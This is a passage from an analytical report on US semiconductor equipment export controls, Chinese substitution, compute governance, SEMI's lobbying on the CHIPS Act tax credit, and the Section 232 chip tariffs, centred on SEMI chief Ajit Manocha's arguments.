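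CSIS also found that the controls affected where the machines come from. The three American companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times all US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. At most about a third of what they sold to China in 2024 can therefore have been shipped from the United States. Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved production abroad to legally avoid controls that covered only shipments from the United States. In 2020, KLA's Rick Wallace told investors that a new ruling would affect tools from California, but apparently not those from its plants in Israel and Singapore. Other motives probably played a part too, and the trade data cannot separate them. Even so, a country can evidently lose factory jobs because of a control while its companies' revenue keeps rising.

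CSIS agrees with SEMI that restrictions with gaps are costly, but draws the opposite conclusion. Allen argues that such restrictions bring nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits, so the United States and its allies should close the gaps.

### Did they speed up Chinese substitution?

China wanted to replace foreign machines well before the United States restricted them. An official 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020. That makes it hard to say how much of China's later effort the controls caused.

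The CSIS study contains the best evidence for Manocha's argument about design-out. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, and more than 800 staff at the company and its suppliers worked on it. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, and Allen attributes the campaign to fear of future controls. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers have more recently required toolmakers to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

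American machines are hard to replace. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 and 3.2% of the world total. McGuire puts their share of the Chinese market at 14%, and the research firm Bernstein puts it at 15%. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before 2022 and only a little more slowly afterwards. CSIS suggests that growth may have slowed because the 2022 and 2023 controls cut those companies off from foreign parts and experts, or because stockpiled foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

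A major gap in these figures is Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no such data, so rapid progress there would not appear in the totals. The figures are also getting old. At SEMICON China 2026, one of SEMI's trade shows, Chinese suppliers dominated the floor while Applied Materials and ASML kept a low profile, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls*. That fits with rising Chinese sales, although foreign companies under political pressure had other reasons to be discreet.

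Allen's comparison with solar power shows that open trade doesn't guarantee that China will keep buying foreign equipment. The United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. But solar equipment is much simpler, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast Chinese chip toolmakers would have grown without controls. On the evidence so far, SEMI was right that controls give Chinese buyers a stronger motive to switch to domestic equipment, but nobody has shown that controls have sped up the switch.

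### What Manocha conceded in 2023

In October 2023, after a Chinese-made smartphone chip had startled American officials, Manocha told The Washington Times that Chinese chips were "one or two generations behind the U.S." He said that advanced machines involved many trade secrets and that it was "an uphill battle for companies that don't have these high-precision tools."

Manocha concedes a good deal here to supporters of controls. If the machines are that hard to copy, a government that can stop every supplier from selling them will hold a fab back. His 2021 letter was mostly about rivals who could step in, so the two positions are compatible. Together they suggest that controls can work for some time, but only if they leave no foreign supplier free to sell. In the same interview he said he had once wanted governments to stay out of the industry, but "Now, I want them in!" He wanted them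 to solve security problems together without disrupting supply chains, and he approved of recent visits to Beijing by Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

McGuire's estimate of the gap is larger. He told Congress that China had been two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and was three behind by 2025, or five counting only processes that China could run without shortages of capacity. He credits the controls, but his count starts before most of them, and the gap also grows when Taiwan's TSMC improves quickly. He helped develop export-control policy and was asking for more controls, so his figures deserve the same caution as SEMI's.

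McGuire also said that China could not make logic chips better than 7 nanometres at scale. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, has since said that Chinese logic chips perform at the level of 7- and 5-nanometre ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). Xie was describing performance, not production volume, so they could both be right if China can make its best chips only in small quantities.

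### Equipment controls, chip controls and compute governance

Chips are useful for governing AI because they are scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out the standard argument. Large amounts of AI hardware are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, governments can deny people access to the hardware, and its supply chain is very concentrated. A government that controls a few suppliers can therefore learn who is building large AI systems and influence who can build them. Manocha has made no known public statement on compute governance or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The rest of this section analyzes how his arguments bear on the subject.

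A country can get computing power for AI by buying chips, renting them in foreign data centres or making its own. Chip controls limit buying, the November 2026 rule limits renting, and equipment controls limit manufacturing. The first two depend on equipment controls because, as McGuire puts it, the United States can regulate China's access to advanced chips only as long as China cannot make them itself.

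The number of chipmaking machines China has matters as well as their quality. McGuire estimated that the best Chinese AI chip of 2025 had 20% of the processing power of the best American one and, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, expected this to fall to 4% by the end of 2027. On those figures, China needed five of its own chips to match one American chip in 2025 and would need 25 by the end of 2027. This leaves out memory, electricity and the difficulty of making many chips work together. China can make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, but only if it has enough machines. McGuire therefore wants to stop China buying any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Many fabs for older chips use it too, so the ban would not be narrowly tailored. It would reach far beyond AI and take away much of the leading toolmakers' Chinese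 revenue.

Chip controls can slow an AI developer within months, because it needs new processors to expand. Equipment controls take longer, because a fab keeps the machines it has already bought. The exception is a ban on servicing, which could give governments leverage over machines already sold. McGuire doubts that China could keep its deep-ultraviolet machines running without ASML's engineers. Dutch and Japanese rules still mostly allow servicing, which the MATCH Act aims to change.

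Manocha's warning about design-out is strongest when applied to governing AI, because a government that uses its leverage carelessly may have less of it when it wants to govern more powerful systems. The loss of insight he warned of in 2021 would also directly hinder a government trying to find out who has computing power. The spread of fabs to more countries matters less, as long as the new fabs still buy from the same few toolmakers.

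The weight his warning deserves depends largely on how long China needs to build competitive chipmaking machines. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced technology. If that is right, strict allied controls could limit China's supply of AI chips through a decade of fast progress in AI, which might justify the lost sales. If China needs only three or four years, the same controls would gain little time and leave China with an equipment industry that no foreign government can restrict.

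## Subsidies, tariffs and the forecast of a trillion-dollar industry

Governments use subsidies and tariffs to influence where companies build fabs, and Manocha has welcomed the competition. In his 2023 Penang interview, a reporter asked him about "chip nationalization", meaning attempts to bring the supply chain home or confine it to allies. "You call it nationalization; I call it chip supremacy," he replied, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Semiconductor*. He thought it "a blessing" that so many countries had made chips a strategic priority, because more hubs would make the industry "less dependent on just a few".

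Manocha did not mean that each country should make everything itself. *Leading The Charge to One Trillion Dollars* (Von Trapp, 2024) quotes his frequent line that "no single CEO, no single company, no single country" can meet the industry's goals for 2030. He told The Washington Times that Japan had all the ingredients for chipmaking but that India still lacked an "eco-system" to support its fabs. Building new hubs is compatible with countries depending on each other if each hub is a second or third place to carry out one step and still relies on other countries for the rest.

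This may also be why Manocha now wants governments involved in the industry, after once wanting them to stay out. A spare hub protects everyone who buys chips, but the company that builds it pays for it, so companies will build too few on their own. SEMI's members also have a more direct interest in duplication, because two fabs need two sets of machines even when one fab could meet demand.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

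Manocha expected growth to fill the extra fabs. He said in Penang that it was "okay to have more multiple hubs" if the industry was going to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. SEMI put revenue at $580 billion in 2022, and he expected $1 trillion by 2030, which required growth of about 7% a year. He said it might take until 2031 or 2032.

His forecast was too cautious. In June 2026 Joe Stockunas, the president of SEMI Americas, said in an announcement that the industry was reaching $1 trillion that year (Read, *SEMICON West 2026 to Spotlight Key Innovations and Market Drivers*). In October Manocha said it had reached that mark several years early (Liu, 2026, *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035*). To grow from $580 billion to $1 trillion in four years, the industry had to grow about 15% a year, twice the rate he had forecast.

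Both statements come from SEMI, and Manocha made his more than two months before the end of 2026, so he can't have been citing a final total for the year. Trade data point to very strong demand for computing hardware. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. That figure counts whole machines and covers one country, so it can't confirm a worldwide total for chips.

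Stockunas credited AI with "driving unprecedented demand" but did not say how much of the growth it accounts for. AI data centres raise chip revenue by buying more processors and memory, and their demand can also make memory scarce and more expensive for everyone else. In the Consumer Technology Association's *Coalition Letter on Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs* (May 2026), a group of trade associations complained of memory shortages and surging memory prices. Some of the growth since 2022 therefore reflects higher prices, so revenue of $1 trillion is a poor guide to how many more fabs the world needs.

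It is unclear what Manocha now expects for 2035. The headline of Liu's interview gives $3 trillion, but in its opening sentence he calls $2 trillion "entirely achievable", with AI and quantum computing driving the growth. The lower figure is safer to attribute to him because it comes with a partial quote. He may have offered $3 trillion as a more hopeful case, or the headline may be a mistake. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, the industry would have to grow about 8% a year to reach $2 trillion and about 13% a year to reach $3 trillion. Both rates start from a year of shortage prices, so either figure will be harder to reach if memory becomes cheap again.

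### Resilience or overcapacity?

The new fabs are less spread out than Manocha's talk of multiple hubs suggests. The Washington Times counted 71 major chipmaking sites due for completion between 2022 and 2026. China had 21 and Taiwan 16, together just over half. The United States and Mexico had 11, Europe and the Middle East 10, Japan eight, and Southeast Asia and South Korea three each. (These add up to 72, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

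A spare fab adds resilience only if it can make the chips that run short. A plant for older chips in Malaysia can't replace a Taiwanese one that makes AI processors. Subsidies can therefore produce too many fabs of one kind and too few of another.

The US government already accuses South Korea of "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. According to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026), the US Trade Representative's office points out that two Korean companies make more than 70% of the world's DRAM and 51% of its NAND flash by sales. This concentration is a good argument for more hubs, but it isn't evidence of overcapacity, and the accusation is hard to reconcile with a memory shortage.

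Flat screens are a better example of what can go wrong. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wrote in November 2026 that China made almost none of the world's flat-panel displays in 2004 but had 72% of the LCD market by 2024, with heavy state funding. Samsung and LG eventually left that market. His account appears in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site inews24. Subsidised overcapacity in one country drove out producers elsewhere and left buyers with fewer manufacturing hubs. Older chips are more exposed to this than advanced ones, because more companies can make them and China already leads in their mass production. Manocha's argument works best for advanced chips and memory, where demand is strong and there are few producers.

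### The CHIPS and Science Act

The United States pays for new hubs mainly through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Act provides $39 billion in manufacturing grants, which companies apply for through the Commerce Department, and a tax credit for investment in plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit, Section 48D of the tax code, is refundable, so a company receives the full amount even if it owes less than that in tax. A plant qualifies only if construction begins by 31 December 2026.

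In 2025, while lawmakers were preparing a large budget bill, SEMI and 16 member companies, including ASML, Lam Research and Micron, wrote to Congress about the credit. According to SEMI's *Public Policy*, a page of staff posts, they asked Congress to extend the credit's deadline and to expand it to cover the whole supply chain, including research and chip design. The heads of the organisations signed the letter, so Manocha presumably signed for SEMI.

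Congress instead raised the credit's rate from 25% to 35% that year but kept the 2026 deadline. According to *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*, a SEMI announcement carried by Read, the credit still excluded materials, specialty chemicals and gases, and design work in July 2026. Toolmakers that build plants in the United States gained from the higher rate, but SEMI's materials members could gain only indirectly, by selling to more fabs.

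Materials companies can apply for grants, though the sums have been small. In 2023 Commerce set aside $500 million, little more than 1% of the $39 billion, for projects by materials and equipment suppliers. It later removed that figure and a cap of $300 million per project, without naming a new total. It accepted initial plans until 1 November 2026.

SEMI has backed a separate bill to close the gap, the Strengthening Essential Manufacturing and Industrial Investment Act, or SEMI Act. The Senate version of May 2025 would extend the credit to materials "integral to semiconductor manufacturing". The House version, introduced that November, would also continue the credit through 2031, according to SEMI (2025). In *Fitzpatrick, Boyle Launch Bipartisan SEMI Act to Reassert U.S. Control* (Office of Congressman Brian Fitzpatrick, 2025), the bill's sponsors say that China has long controlled the global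 market for lithography materials, process chemicals and other inputs. That claim is too broad, since Japan leads in advanced chemicals. The 2019 dispute between Japan and South Korea is a better argument for the bill, because it showed how much a fab depends on a few imported chemicals even when an ally makes them.

By late 2026 SEMI's most urgent concern was the credit's deadline. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host large Samsung and TSMC plants, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. 박 reported on 27 November that the bill was with the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders from both parties had promised in August to pursue an extension. Without an extension, a company must break ground by the end of December to get back 35% of its qualifying costs.

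Stockunas, who has made most of SEMI's public case for the credit, says the deadline is already creating uncertainty for companies planning projects. SEMI also cites competition from South Korea, which offers incentives of 20–30% on qualifying investment. The main argument against an extension is that taxpayers would pay for fabs that the AI boom would finance anyway. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls letting the credit expire the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out.

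SEMI projects that US investment in fabs and advanced packaging could rise from $24 billion in 2025 to as much as $81 billion a year by 2030. If all $81 billion qualified, a 35% credit would cost about $28 billion a year. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of American chip projects since the Act passed, but grants, tariff threats and rising demand also encouraged these projects, so the total doesn't show how much the credit achieved. The credit probably affects where companies build more than whether they build. It is therefore more useful for resilience than for raising the world's total output, and countries can end up bidding against one another for the same fab.

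### From the Section 232 investigation to the chip tariff

Tariffs push companies to build in the United States by making imports more expensive. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose them after the Commerce Department investigates how imports of a product affect national security. On 1 April 2025, Commerce opened such an investigation into chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. It covered products ranging from bare wafers to finished electronics, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Initiates Section 232 National Security Investigation* (2025).

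SEMI submitted comments by the May deadline. According to its later summary, it argued that the supply chain has specialised, interdependent parts that companies cannot quickly copy or move. It also opposed "stacking", in which an importer pays several tariffs on the same item. Cooney made a similar case that April in SEMI's *tariffs*, another page of staff posts, and urged Washington to coordinate with allies to avoid retaliation. He wrote that Manocha and Stockunas had met with officials and in Congress, with tariffs at the top of the agenda. Manocha has made no known public statement of his own about the investigation.

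On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced processors. He exempted seven uses, including research, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centres. SEMI (2026) said it was "encouraged" by the targeted approach and by the rule against stacking tariffs.

SEMI had criticized tariffs much more harshly in 2019. It testified against tariffs on Chinese goods, estimated that American and Chinese duties would cost its members nearly $800 million a year in total, and joined a letter asking the administration not to escalate. It still lists "the reduction and elimination of tariffs" among its core trade principles. But the 2019 tariffs had hit its members' machines and materials, while the 2026 tariff fell on AI processors and spared most of their buyers. SEMI also had good reason to be polite in 2026, because the president had reserved the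 right to go further.

Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains that the January proclamation explicitly provides for possible tariffs on chipmaking equipment too. A Commerce Department report that would help decide the future of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year. It and 18 other associations, but not SEMI, signed the May 2026 letter asking the administration not to impose wider chip tariffs.

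Broader chip tariffs were still a threat in early December 2026. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. On 4 December, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's site in Arizona, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. His trade office has also proposed duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods, but these would exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

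### What a tariff on tools would do to a subsidised fab

Suppose a chipmaker builds a $10 billion fab in Arizona, spends $4 billion of that on imported machines, and can claim the credit on the whole amount. At 35%, the credit is worth $3.5 billion, so the fab costs the company $6.5 billion.

If the imported machines faced a 25% tariff and the toolmakers passed it on in full, the fab's price would rise by $1 billion. If the duty counted as part of the machines' cost for tax purposes, the credit would rise by $350 million and the company would pay $7.15 billion, 10% more than without the tariff. That increase would cancel almost a fifth of the subsidy. A rival building the same fab in South Korea wouldn't pay the American duty.

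The Semiconductor Industry Association gave the same warning in its comments on the investigation, writing that untargeted tariffs could make American companies less competitive by raising the cost of making chips at home (SIA, 2025). Lutnick's exemption would solve the problem only if it covered the tools a company buys as well as the chips it sells.

Tariffs aimed at other goods may also raise chipmakers' costs. In August 2026 the White House put a 15% tariff and price floors on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers, according to Reuters' *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026). A separate Section 232 investigation, into robots and industrial machinery, led to a presidential proclamation on 28 October. SEMI said its comments on that investigation had asked the government to exclude essential machinery that American suppliers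 can't yet provide, and to reduce or waive tariffs for companies investing in US plants.

Export controls can work against subsidies too. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of South Korea's SK hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND flash plants in upstate New York. SK hynix wanted to help pay for them with revenue from an expanded fab in Dalian, China. The expansion needed American machines, but the US government did not grant the export licences. Lee reports that Solidigm has scrapped the New York plants.

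This looks like the harm from slow licensing that Manocha warned Raimondo about in 2021. But supporters of controls could reply that the United States should not help expand a memory fab in China, even to gain one at home. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, with mass production due in the second half of 2029. The plant won't make the NAND flash that Solidigm had planned to produce in New York.
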